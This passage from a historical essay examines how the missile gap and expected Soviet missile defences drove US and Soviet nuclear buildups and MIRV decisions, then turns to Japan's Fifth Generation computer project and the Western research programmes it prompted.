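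Eisenhower rejected the shelters and most of the other spending, but he agreed to spread bombers over more bases, keep some of them on alert and buy more missiles in stages. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he told Congress that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed every sign of being the same. His final budget provided for 19 Polaris submarines and about 540 Minuteman missiles, roughly half of the Polaris and Minuteman force that the United States eventually deployed. Although Eisenhower did not believe in the missile gap, some of this buildup may still have been due to it, because he was under constant pressure from people who did.

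### How the United States arrived at 1,000 Minutemen

John F. Kennedy spent much of the 1960 campaign accusing the administration of letting the country fall behind. The charge was wrong, but it was close to what the intelligence agencies were reporting. According to the CIA, the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was still largely unchanged at the time of the election.

On 6 February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House quickly disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles. He had promised voters more missiles, and withdrawing that promise on the basis of secret intelligence that was still in dispute would have been awkward.

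The table compares the two presidents' planned forces with the intelligence they had. It leaves out the older Atlas and Titan missiles and counts 16 missiles for each submarine.

| Date of plan | Latest US estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Polaris submarines | Minutemen | Total missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | About 50 to 200 by mid-1961 | 19 | 540 | 844 |
| March 1961 | The same | 29 | 600 | 1,064 |
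| January 1962 | 10–25 in September 1961 | 41 | 800 | 1,456 |
| Late 1964 | About 200 | 41 | 1,000 | 1,656 |

Eisenhower's last budget accounts for 51 percent of the final missile total and Kennedy's first changes for 13 percent. The remaining 36 percent, nearly 600 missiles, came after the September 1961 estimate showed that the gap was false. Bird and Bird write that this estimate gave the government a basis for rationalising its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. McNamara cancelled some weapons in those years, including a rail-based version of Minuteman, but the planned number of missiles kept growing.

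The Australian strategist Desmond Ball reconstructed these decisions in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980). In his account, the number of Minuteman missiles came from political bargaining, not from a calculation of what the United States needed. The Air Force wanted several thousand, and General Thomas Power, who commanded its bombers and missiles, had talked of 10,000. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. McNamara looked for a figure that the Air Force and its supporters in Congress would accept. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam's history of the administration, McNamara tells Kennedy that 950 is the smallest number he can take to Congress without getting murdered. McNamara had earlier planned for 1,200 but stopped at 1,000 in late 1964.

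This is close to a decision to go ahead after the threat had shrunk, which would support the domestic explanation, but the evidence is less clear because other dangers had appeared. In the summer and autumn of 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over West Berlin, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Analysts also still expected the Soviet force to grow. The State Department's text of the March 1963 estimate forecast 250 to 325 Soviet launchers by mid-1964, when the actual figure was 209. But even a force of the size forecast did not require 1,000 Minutemen on top of 656 Polaris missiles.

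### McNamara's admission

In his 1967 San Francisco speech, McNamara said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces. He was talking about Soviet plans, which satellites could not photograph, though people often quote the remark as a confession that the missile gap caused the American buildup. In the same passage, he said that the Soviet Union had only a very small ICBM force when he took office in 1961, and that there was no evidence it meant to build as many as it could.

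McNamara was therefore planning for the worst case, based on what Soviet factories could produce, rather than acting on a belief in a missile gap. His explanation leaves out the bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. He also had a reason in 1967 to describe the episode as an honest mistake about a rival, because he was using the speech to argue that an American missile defence would provoke another such buildup.

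The false estimates probably sped up work on the first American missiles and gave Kennedy a promise to keep, but they explain much less about why the number of American missiles passed 1,000.

### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The Kennedy administration meant the speech partly as a warning over Berlin. Bird and Bird note that the September estimate had exposed Khrushchev's pretence of superiority just as that crisis was reaching its peak.

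Soviet leaders already knew how weak they were. According to The New York Review of Books, Khrushchev's memoirs show that he had been anxious about it since the late 1950s. They learned from Gilpatric that the Americans knew it too. For four years Khrushchev had used boasts about mass production as a substitute for missiles, and the boasts no longer worked. If that is one reason why the Soviet Union later built up its missile force, the buildup resulted partly from the correction of the American error as well as from the error itself.

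In 1962 Khrushchev tried another inexpensive solution by secretly sending medium-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. The Soviets planned to put 40 launchers on the island, 16 of them for a longer-range type of missile. American analysts later estimated that the Soviets had 80 to 85 ICBM launchers at the end of that year, so the Cuban missiles would have increased the number of launchers able to hit the United States by about half, at a fraction of the cost of new ICBMs.

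Historians still argue about how much American superiority influenced Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. To the extent that he was trying to catch up, the deployment was a Soviet response to the American buildup, and it came within about a year and a half of Kennedy's first missile request. After Kennedy forced him to take the missiles home, the only way left to catch up was the expensive one, building more long-range missiles.

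### Why the Soviet Union built so many ICBMs

The Soviet force grew slowly at first and levelled off at about 200 launchers in 1964, then grew by more than 250 silos a year from 1967 to 1969. By 1972 the Soviet Union had finished or was building about 1,600. Four common explanations for this growth are American superiority, humiliation over Cuba, the fall of Khrushchev in October 1964, and pressure from the Soviet defence industry.

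The best evidence that Soviet leaders reacted to American superiority is that they seem to have started with a much smaller goal. The Strategy Bridge, drawing on a history by Steven Zaloga, reports that in the early 1960s they considered about 200 ICBMs a viable deterrent. If so, the growth of the American force is an obvious possible reason they later wanted more. In the March 1963 estimate, American analysts judged that Soviet leaders knew how many missiles the United States was planning and were "far from willing to accept" inferiority, though the analysts expected them to compensate by means other than matching American numbers.

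Soviet leaders may have paused at 200 only because they were waiting for a better missile, as they had with the SS-6. And if they merely wanted to match the United States, they might have stopped near the 1,054 ICBMs it had from 1967 (1,000 Minutemen and 54 Titans). A Soviet planner could answer that the United States was still far ahead in bombers and submarine missiles.

The dates partly fit the view that the Cuban missile crisis prompted the buildup. The Soviet government ordered the development of the SS-11, the small ICBM that supplied most of the new launchers, in March 1963, five months after the crisis. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, is said to have warned the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this again. Kistiakowsky, in The New York Review of Books, calls the Soviet motive unclear but surmises that the decision followed from Khrushchev's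 failure in Cuba. However, the government had ordered the larger SS-9 in April 1962, before any missile left for Cuba. The humiliation in Cuba was also partly a result of American superiority, which was one reason the Soviets sent the missiles and one reason they had to withdraw them.

The change of leadership fits the dates less well as an explanation for the buildup, because both missiles were in development before Khrushchev fell. In February 1963 he gave a speech that American analysts read as putting military needs ahead of consumers, and perhaps as a sign of higher military spending than he had planned. He also had his own reason to want missiles, because he hoped to rely on them and shrink the army.

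The new leaders may still have affected the numbers. Khrushchev often cancelled weapons early in their development and sometimes cut whole classes, such as artillery and surface ships. Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded him, came from the defence industry and disliked decisions that would make enemies. A programme that Khrushchev might have trimmed was less likely to be cut under Brezhnev, which makes the fourth explanation relevant here.

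### The official history and the interviews

The Pentagon commissioned an official history of the strategic arms competition from 1945 to 1972, which Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe finished in 1981. They could use classified American records, but for Soviet decisions they had to rely on intelligence reports and published sources. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite the history against the action-reaction model, quoting a passage in which the historians deny that either country developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. Few people would defend the view the historians reject there, and the passage is consistent with a Soviet response that was delayed and mixed with other motives.

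After the Cold War, a Pentagon contractor interviewed people from the Soviet side. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the interviews and compares them with American assessments. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), uses the same material and explains how he gathered it. From 1990 he held private conversations in Moscow with generals, weapons designers, military analysts and Communist Party officials. Where he could, he asked each person the same questions, kept the witnesses apart and went back to them over several years. He also tried repeatedly to get into the Party and Defence Ministry archives for the years after 1960, without success.

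Hines traced the number of Soviet weapons, though not their quality, mainly to the defence industry's need for steady production, which the armed forces had surprisingly little power to resist. One officer in the missile forces recalled up to 12 types of ICBM in service at once. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence industry for the Party's Central Committee, described a factory director who asked Dmitrii Ustinov, the Defence Minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, the director asked how else he was supposed to feed his workers, and Ustinov took them.

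From this Hines concluded that inaccurate American estimates had made little difference to the arms race, because Soviet production was relatively unresponsive to anything the United States did. If the United States had cut back its programmes, he wrote, the Soviet Union would probably have kept building in the hope of gaining superiority.

Some of the same witnesses described a Soviet reaction. General Andriian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff for 26 years, said that a sense of falling behind had stimulated the rapid development of ICBMs, including the SS-11. Almost all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, recalled that satellite photographs showed American silos close together and, by Soviet standards, poorly protected. The General Staff inferred that the missiles were not meant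 to survive an attack and so must be for starting one. By Kataev's figures, however, American silos in the late 1960s could withstand about ten times the pressure that Soviet ones could. Soviet planners seem to have read hostile intent into American forces, much as American analysts had with Soviet forces.

The interviews are a weaker guide to the 1960s than to later years. They cover the period from 1965, after the government had ordered both of the main missiles. Their most striking stories about industry come from the 1970s, when Brezhnev was too ill to govern and Ustinov, who had spent his career in arms production, became Defence Minister. Industry was already gaining power in 1965, when the government reorganised the arms ministries, but it can't have had the same freedom under Khrushchev.

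Recollections can also be wrong. Danilevich listed American MIRVs among the advances that had made the Soviet Union feel behind and so led to the SS-11. The SS-11 entered service in 1966, about four years before the first American missile with MIRVs. His general recollection may be right, but he got the order of events wrong, and deciding who reacted to whom depends on that order.

Generals also had a motive to blame industry for the waste. Kataev's testimony is more persuasive on this point because he came from the department that represented industry's interests in the Party. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had set the size of the force.

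The most likely explanation is that American superiority, made more painful by the Cuban missile crisis, persuaded Soviet leaders that 200 missiles were too few, and that Brezhnev's reluctance to refuse anyone and the factories' need for orders helped push the total far beyond 1,000. If so, the Soviet Union did respond to the American buildup, but that response doesn't explain everything it built.

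### What arrived was late and different

In late 1957 analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 ICBMs by 1961. It reached that number in about 1967, after the situation that had made the forecast frightening was over. According to the CIA's 1968 review, analysts saw mid-1961 as the moment of greatest danger because American bombers and missiles would still be on unprotected bases that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy. They expected the danger to pass once the United States had put its missiles in hardened silos. When the 500th Soviet missile was ready, nearly all of the 1,000 Minutemen were in such silos and most of the 41 missile submarines were in service.

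By 1970 the Soviet Union did lead in ICBMs, with 1,371 launchers to America's 1,054, but the missile-gap warnings of 1958 had been about the early 1960s. The fourth link, in which the response brings the rival to the level first feared, holds for the number of missiles but not for the date or the danger.

The weakest link is the second, between the estimates and the American buildup. If analysts had known all along how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and Kennedy had kept to Eisenhower's last plan, the United States would still have had 844 Minuteman and Polaris missiles, about four for each Soviet ICBM in 1964. Soviet leaders who disliked inferiority would still have had good reason to build more, and Soviet arms makers would have been just as eager for the work. The missile gap therefore passes Biggs's counterfactual test only if the false estimates account for many of Eisenhower's 844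 missiles as well as Kennedy's additions, or if Soviet leaders would have accepted a ratio of four to one but not eight to one.

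## Expected Soviet missile defences and the American decision to build MIRVs

During the bomber and missile gaps, Americans feared Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. In the 1960s, they also came to fear that Soviet defences could stop American missiles, as analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. One American response was to develop MIRVs, which let a single missile hit several targets. The Soviet Union ended up defending only one city, but the United States deployed MIRVs anyway, and the Soviet Union deployed its own four years later.

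### How extra warheads defeat a defence

Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, which a missile defence threatens. Suppose a Soviet surprise attack destroyed 900 of 1,000 American missiles. The remaining 100 could still devastate Soviet cities, so Soviet leaders would have good reason not to attack. But if they also had 100 interceptors, each able to destroy one warhead, they might hope to stop them all. A defence far too small to stop a full American attack could still weaken deterrence.

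With three warheads on each missile, the 100 surviving missiles would deliver 300 warheads, and 200 would get through. The Soviet Union would have to triple its interceptors to stop them all, while the United States would need no additional missiles. With ten warheads on each missile, 900 would get through. Interceptors also sometimes miss, so a defender would want to fire at least two at each warhead and would run out at least twice as fast.

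*MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a classified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, calls this exhaustion. It also describes saturation, in which warheads arrive too quickly for the defence to deal with them all.

Some Polaris missiles already carried a simpler device, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), which dropped three unguided warheads in a cluster. Time's *Busload of Megatons* likened the MIRV to a bus that travels above the atmosphere and lets off warheads over chosen targets. Albert Wohlstetter drew too sharp a distinction when he told senators in 1969 that MRVs were the counter to missile defence and that MIRVs were a reaction to scattered, vulnerable targets. American analysts thought the Soviet interceptor might use a single large nuclear explosion in space, which might destroy a whole cluster. MIRVs can approach even a single target along separate paths, so they had some extra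 value against a defence.

### What the agencies expected

In October 1961 a Soviet official announced that an interceptor had successfully hit a warhead. In the March 1963 National Intelligence Estimate, American analysts said that missile defence might become the largest new Soviet military programme, and they expected a system around Leningrad to start working that year. According to the State Department's text, they thought Soviet leaders would probably protect 20 to 25 cities over five or six years if they developed a defence they considered reasonably effective. The analysts had no basis for judging whether or when that would happen.

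By November 1965 American intelligence analysts were more confident. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965) reported that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy a missile defence at Moscow and would extend it to other major cities and industrial areas. According to the report, the defence could cover 20 to 30 areas by 1975, which together held a quarter of the Soviet population and more than half of Soviet industry.

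Americans called the Moscow interceptor Galosh. The 1967 NIE, also titled *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, predicted 96 launchers, each needing about half an hour to reload. Ten missiles with ten warheads each could have used up the first salvo, and one American missile submarine carried 16. The system's northern early-warning radars also could not detect submarine missiles coming from behind them, and no part of the system could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. By October 1968 the Soviet Union had substantially cut back the plan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968). It eventually completed 64 launchers.

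A second set of sites caused a longer argument. The CIA reported that satellite photographs of a complex near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, showed five launch sites with six launch positions each. The positions strongly resembled one at the Soviet antimissile test range. More than 40 such complexes had appeared by 1967, many of them forming barriers across the likely routes of an attack. If this "Tallinn line" was a missile defence, the Soviet Union was already protecting much of its territory.

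| | November 1965 | 1967 | October 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text of the NIE | Probably a long-range air defence | Air defence | Air defence, unlikely to have an ABM role |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | More likely a missile defence | ABM role unlikely, but possible | Agreed with the main text |
| Army | More likely a missile defence | Some ABM capability where large radars gave warning | Dissented |
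| Air Force | More likely a missile defence | Probably built to stop both aircraft and missiles | Dissented |
| Navy | More likely an air defence, but too early to be confident | Negligible ABM capability | No dissent |

The Tallinn system, which Americans named the SA-5, was an air defence. In 1967 the majority argued that turning it into a missile defence would take a new missile, a new radar and fire-control system, and warning from other radars. General Jack Thomas, the head of Air Force intelligence, replied that the Soviet Union was installing more radars than he thought the bomber threat could explain. But Soviet leaders may have taken that threat more seriously than he did. The same NIE describes Soviet air defence as a series of reactions to American aircraft, and the Tallinn system as following the development of American bombers that could launch missiles from a distance. If that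 is right, some American officials mistook a reaction to their own bombers for a new threat to their missiles.

The dissenters also relied on what the system might do with equipment that nobody had seen. The Defense Intelligence Agency reasoned that, with suitable nuclear warheads and computers, the system could defend its own sites and their surroundings. In *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, Sayre Stevens of the CIA criticised a similar argument about a radar at the Soviet test range. A colleague had devised a hypothetical missile defence that fitted the radar's appearance and signals, and shown mathematically that it would work. Stevens answered that technical intelligence could only narrow down the possibilities, because many systems might fit the same evidence and the Soviet Union might be building none of them.

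The Army and the Air Force held out longest, and both stood to gain from a high estimate of the threat. The Army wanted to build an American missile defence, and the Air Force wanted better missiles. But the Navy gave the lowest estimate, even though it could have used the Tallinn line to justify its own new missile.

### Who wanted MIRVs

By 1962 scientists were widely discussing MIRVs. In the autumn of 1964, while reviewing the next budget, the Defense Department decided to develop them for the Air Force's Minuteman and for a new submarine missile, which President Johnson named Poseidon in January 1965. Minuteman could not lift much, so in 1966 the government chose to enlarge its third stage, creating Minuteman III (National Security Archive, *Multiple Independently Targetable Re-entry Vehicles (MIRVs)*).

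John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told senators in 1968 that the idea for MIRVs came from planners who had found in 1961 and 1962 that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. He said the planners noticed only later that MIRVs would work equally well against a missile defence. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, said the next year that Congress had been funding MIRVs before anyone knew of Galosh, the Soviet missile defence system. Leitenberg, in *The Origin of MIRV*, takes this testimony as very strong evidence that the wish to cover more targets drove the programme.

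The testimony supports a weaker conclusion, because Laird's dates rule out a reaction to Galosh, but MIRVs could still have been a reaction to a defence that analysts expected. According to Ruchonnet, the United States had confirmed by 1960 that the Soviet Union was developing one. Ruchonnet concludes that getting through defences and covering more targets would each have justified MIRVs on its own.

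Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), a detailed study of the decision, found that several groups supported the MIRV programme for different reasons. The Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* uses Greenwood's evidence to show that some of these groups needed a lot of persuading.

McNamara had two uses for MIRVs besides insurance against a Soviet defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American ABM system, and he could point to MIRVs as proof that such systems were futile. The Chiefs also wanted many more ICBMs, and MIRVs let him refuse while still giving them more warheads.

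The Air Force was reluctant to accept MIRVs because it liked large warheads, and each of the three on a Minuteman III had only about a seventh of the yield of the single warhead on earlier Minutemen. Its staff also saw that MIRVs would weaken the case for more missiles. According to Greenwood, the Air Force accepted MIRVs as a way to get more warheads only when that case was "hopeless". McNamara's office helped to win the Air Force over by paying for a separate multi-megaton warhead, the Mark 17.

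Several small warheads could do more damage to most targets than one large one. In 1967 Paul Nitze compared for Congress a single ten-megaton warhead with ten 50-kiloton warheads, which together had a twentieth of the yield. The ten small ones would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected military targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

Most naval officers saw missile submarines as a distraction from fighting at sea, and they feared the Poseidon missile would take money from shipbuilding. Nitze, as Secretary of the Navy, had to bring in outside pressure to get Poseidon approved. Civilians in the Pentagon then wanted each missile to carry three Mark 17 warheads to use against hardened targets. The Navy's missile office did not want to depend on a warhead it shared with the Air Force. It proposed up to 14 small warheads instead, and won partly by arguing that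 a larger number would get through a missile defence more easily.

This is the clearest case of the expected Soviet defence changing what the United States built. A submarine with 16 missiles would have carried 48 warheads under the civilians' plan and could carry up to 224 under the Navy's. But even here, the missile office had its own reasons for preferring the small warhead.

Herbert York, the former Livermore director, thought that officials could hardly have stopped MIRVs, because several lines of research were leading to them, including work on a rocket stage that could place several satellites in different orbits. Leitenberg replies that technology "supplies the means, not the reasons". Early Soviet Venus probes had used a somewhat similar technique, releasing a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, but this had not led the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs. The comparison counts against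 the idea that the invention was enough by itself, though it does not show that the United States could have resisted as easily.

### Why MIRVs went ahead without a large defence to defeat

Minuteman III and Poseidon first flew in August 1968. That October the intelligence agencies, except the Army's and the Air Force's, judged that the Tallinn system was unlikely to be a missile defence, but Foster was still citing it in Congress in 1969. In testimony quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster also called MIRVs a "hedge" that could become negotiable if the Soviet Union turned out not to be protecting its cities.

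The United States kept deploying MIRVs as a hedge against Soviet missile defences even after the danger from those defences shrank. Minuteman III entered service in June 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors at two sites, and two years later they agreed to halve those limits. The United States went on to deploy 550 Minuteman IIIs, with 1,650 warheads, and more than 5,000 warheads on submarines. If a surprise attack had destroyed four fifths of these warheads, and 200 Soviet interceptors had then each stopped one, about 1,100 would still have got through.

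In March 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, whether the United States needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union did not deploy a missile defence. Schlesinger said that it did not, and that "we would not deploy it in the absence of ABM". By then the first MIRVs had been in service for almost four years. Schlesinger defended further research as insurance in case the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty. That is a reasonable argument for being able to overwhelm a new defence, but it does not explain why the United States needed thousands of extra warheads while the treaty held.

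The growth of the Soviet missile force explains more. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side of the talks from the White House, later called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not the warheads on them. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that the talks hastened MIRVs for this reason. The American decision to develop MIRVs came five years before the talks began, so the talks can hardly have caused it, but they did make each permitted launcher more valuable.

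Neither government tried hard to ban MIRVs. According to the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, the American proposal would have let the United States keep making and storing the MIRVs it had already tested. The Soviet proposal would have banned production, although nobody could verify such a ban, and allowed the Soviet Union to run its own tests. An official advisory committee under John McCloy told Nixon that the United States could monitor a ban on flight tests without sending inspectors.

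William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, recalled that a ban on MIRVs would have provoked "a bloody fight" in the administration and Congress. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon considers domestic politics a secondary cause, because Nixon and Kissinger were willing to anger the same hard-liners by opening relations with China and giving up a nationwide missile defence. He gives more weight to the number of Soviet missiles and the American wish to be able to destroy Soviet forces.

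After the expected Soviet defence failed to appear, supporters of MIRVs did to some extent change their justification, as one would expect if domestic interests were behind the programme. But one of their two main later arguments, that MIRVs could cover more targets, had been among the original reasons, and the other cited Soviet missiles that did exist.

### The Soviet MIRVs

American intelligence expected the first Soviet MIRVs in 1971, but they did not enter service until 1974. The new Soviet missiles were much larger than Minuteman III, and the three main types carried four, six and eight warheads. Senator Henry Jackson had warned in 1972 that the Soviet Union's bigger missiles would let it take a lead in warheads that the United States could not reduce. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. The highest forecast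 made in 1974 was that the Soviet Union would have 14,000 by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number in the Soviet plans that Podvig describes.

MIRVs made striking first more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one missile, but a single missile with ten warheads can attack five silos. The American fear of a "window of vulnerability" rested on this arithmetic. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon doubts that he was being candid, because the officials involved knew that allowing MIRVs would multiply warheads and endanger land-based missiles.

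The dates are consistent with the Soviet Union developing MIRVs in reaction to the American ones. McNamara described MIRVs publicly in September 1967, the United States tested them the following summer, and the Soviet Union began developing its three main MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970. Podvig attributes the Soviet decision mainly to a wish for more warheads to retaliate with. More numerous and more accurate American warheads would have strengthened that wish, but so would the American missile defence that Nixon announced in 1969.

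Gray argues that Soviet deployments in the 1970s showed that the arms-race arguments against American MIRVs had little merit. But opponents had warned that the Soviet Union would build MIRVs too, and it did. The deployments count against the opponents only if the Soviet Union would have built the same force even if the United States had not built MIRVs. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that Moscow did not follow when the United States later removed MIRVs from its ICBMs. But that is weak evidence about what prompted the Soviet programme in 1969.

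The domestic view explains the American decision best, although the groups involved did not take the sides one would expect. Civilians in the Pentagon pushed for MIRVs, while much of the Air Force and Navy resisted. The view that rivals arm for their own reasons fits the details of the Soviet force, since the design bureaus influenced how many kinds of missile the Soviet Union built, but it explains the timing less well.

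Fear of falling behind had a smaller effect. It made MIRVs easier to justify in Washington and helped to put more warheads on submarines, but the United States would probably have built MIRVs without it. The fear was not self-fulfilling, because the Soviet Union never built a nationwide defence. MIRVs may have helped to prevent one by making a large defence look hopeless. Ruchonnet reports speculation that their cost advantage over defences led to the 1972 agreements. If so, the forecast of a Soviet missile defence was closer to what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, one that prevents its own fulfilment. But MIRVs also left American missiles facing thousands of Soviet warheads.

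## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western reaction

Governments can overrate a rival's civilian technology as well as its weapons. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced at a conference that it would develop a new generation of computers, which it counted as the fifth. *Introduction to the fifth generation*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that Japan had separate national projects for supercomputers and robots. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had begun large computer research programmes, and supporters of each had cited Japan when arguing for it.

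### What Japan set out to build

MITI wanted computers that could draw conclusions from stored facts, a process called logical inference. For example, from the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a computer can infer that Ann is Carol's grandmother. With thousands of facts and rules about diseases or machine parts, it might use the same method to diagnose a patient or find a fault.

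In 1982 the Japanese government and several computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory, led it. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes a plan to combine logic programming with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out the steps, so different processors can follow different chains of inference at the same time.

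The project's timetable allowed three years for initial research, four for building subsystems and three for a working prototype, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*. The planners wanted the prototype to make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, at a time when a typical workstation made about 100,000.

The project cost about ¥54 billion over eleven years, according to Japan's IPSJ Computer Museum. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to about $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* states that the budget for each stage depended on what the previous stage had achieved.

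### How the project looked from abroad

Some of the alarm abroad came from Japan's own targets. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo to American intelligence agencies, attached a list of these targets from the computer press. One target was a system that would, within ten years, translate between several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. It would get 90 percent right, leave the rest to people, and cost no more than 30 percent as much as human translation. Other systems would give advice on subjects such as medical diagnosis, using at least 10,000 rules.

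But foreigners also often confused the project with Japan's supercomputer project, which aimed at very fast arithmetic for science and engineering. In January 1984, Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer* listed supercomputers among the Fifth Generation project's goals. That year, Fuchi told *Creative Computing* that the project's real impact would be on personal computers, and that its purpose was to develop basic technology. *Fifth Generation Supercomputers*, an American government paper of April 1985, treated the two projects together but acknowledged that Japan kept them apart. It warned that Japan could "leap-frog" the American computer industry.

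Conflating Japan's supercomputer and Fifth Generation projects made the threat seem more credible than it was. Three Japanese companies had recently begun selling supercomputers, but nobody had built a machine that could reason as the Fifth Generation plan described.

Many Americans also judged the project by Japan's success in other industries. In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to look at what Japan had done to American carmakers. He said computers would be next. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, recounts the exchange.

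Japan's success in cars and memory chips was a poor guide to how the Fifth Generation project would do, because the project depended on new software. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, describes most of Japan's earlier joint software projects as embarrassing failures. From 1966, a joint company with 200 engineers and a ¥2 billion subsidy tried and completely failed to create a common programming language for incompatible computers. Ten years later, 17 firms began work on an automated "software factory" with ¥7.5 billion. After five years they had about 20 separate tools, which they never combined into one system. A project on recognising Japanese characters and other images did better, but the overall record in 1982 was good reason to expect the Fifth Generation to struggle.

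### A warning and a sceptical review

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, who led one of the groups that pioneered expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems in fields such as chemistry and medicine. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They predicted that "knowledge engineering", the craft of building such programs, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it made a systematic effort to compete. An extract in a computer magazine (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) began with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu and the value of knowledge in war.

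Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and suggested DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the agencies that could respond. According to Roland and Shiman, other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously.

John McCarthy, who had created LISP, the main programming language of American AI research, visited ICOT and came away much less worried. McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), which he drafted for the magazine Reason, describes ICOT's staff as about 40 people, all under 35 and on loan from computer companies for three years. He expected them to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted they would achieve the larger goal, because the plan never defined how intelligent the machines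 should be and required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He asked who at ICOT was working on common-sense reasoning and was told that no one was.

McCarthy also objected to "apocalyptic language" that made it sound as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He joked that an American project of the same size, staffed in proportion to the graduates American universities produced, would have 20 engineers and 20 lawyers.

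McCarthy had a stake in the debate, since he worked on common-sense reasoning in AI and wanted the government to fund researchers' own proposals instead of a central plan. But others could easily check what he said about ICOT. He noted in an earlier draft of his review that ICOT held open conferences in English and welcomed foreign scientists. Visitors could count the staff themselves, while analysts of the missile gap had to wait for satellite images.

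### Four Western programmes

The table shows what the West spent. The American figures come from Roland and Shiman, and the British ones from Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986).

| Programme | Began | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years, from the Pentagon |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC (United States) | 1983 | About $300 million over eight years, from member companies |
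| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years: £200 million from government and £150 million from industry |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's currency unit, over five years, half of it from industry |

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computer office, thought that spending cuts in the 1970s had left computing research short of money. In the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its Fifth Generation project, he suggested a major new programme, which became Strategic Computing, to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was no great threat to the United States but would be very useful for getting money from Congress.

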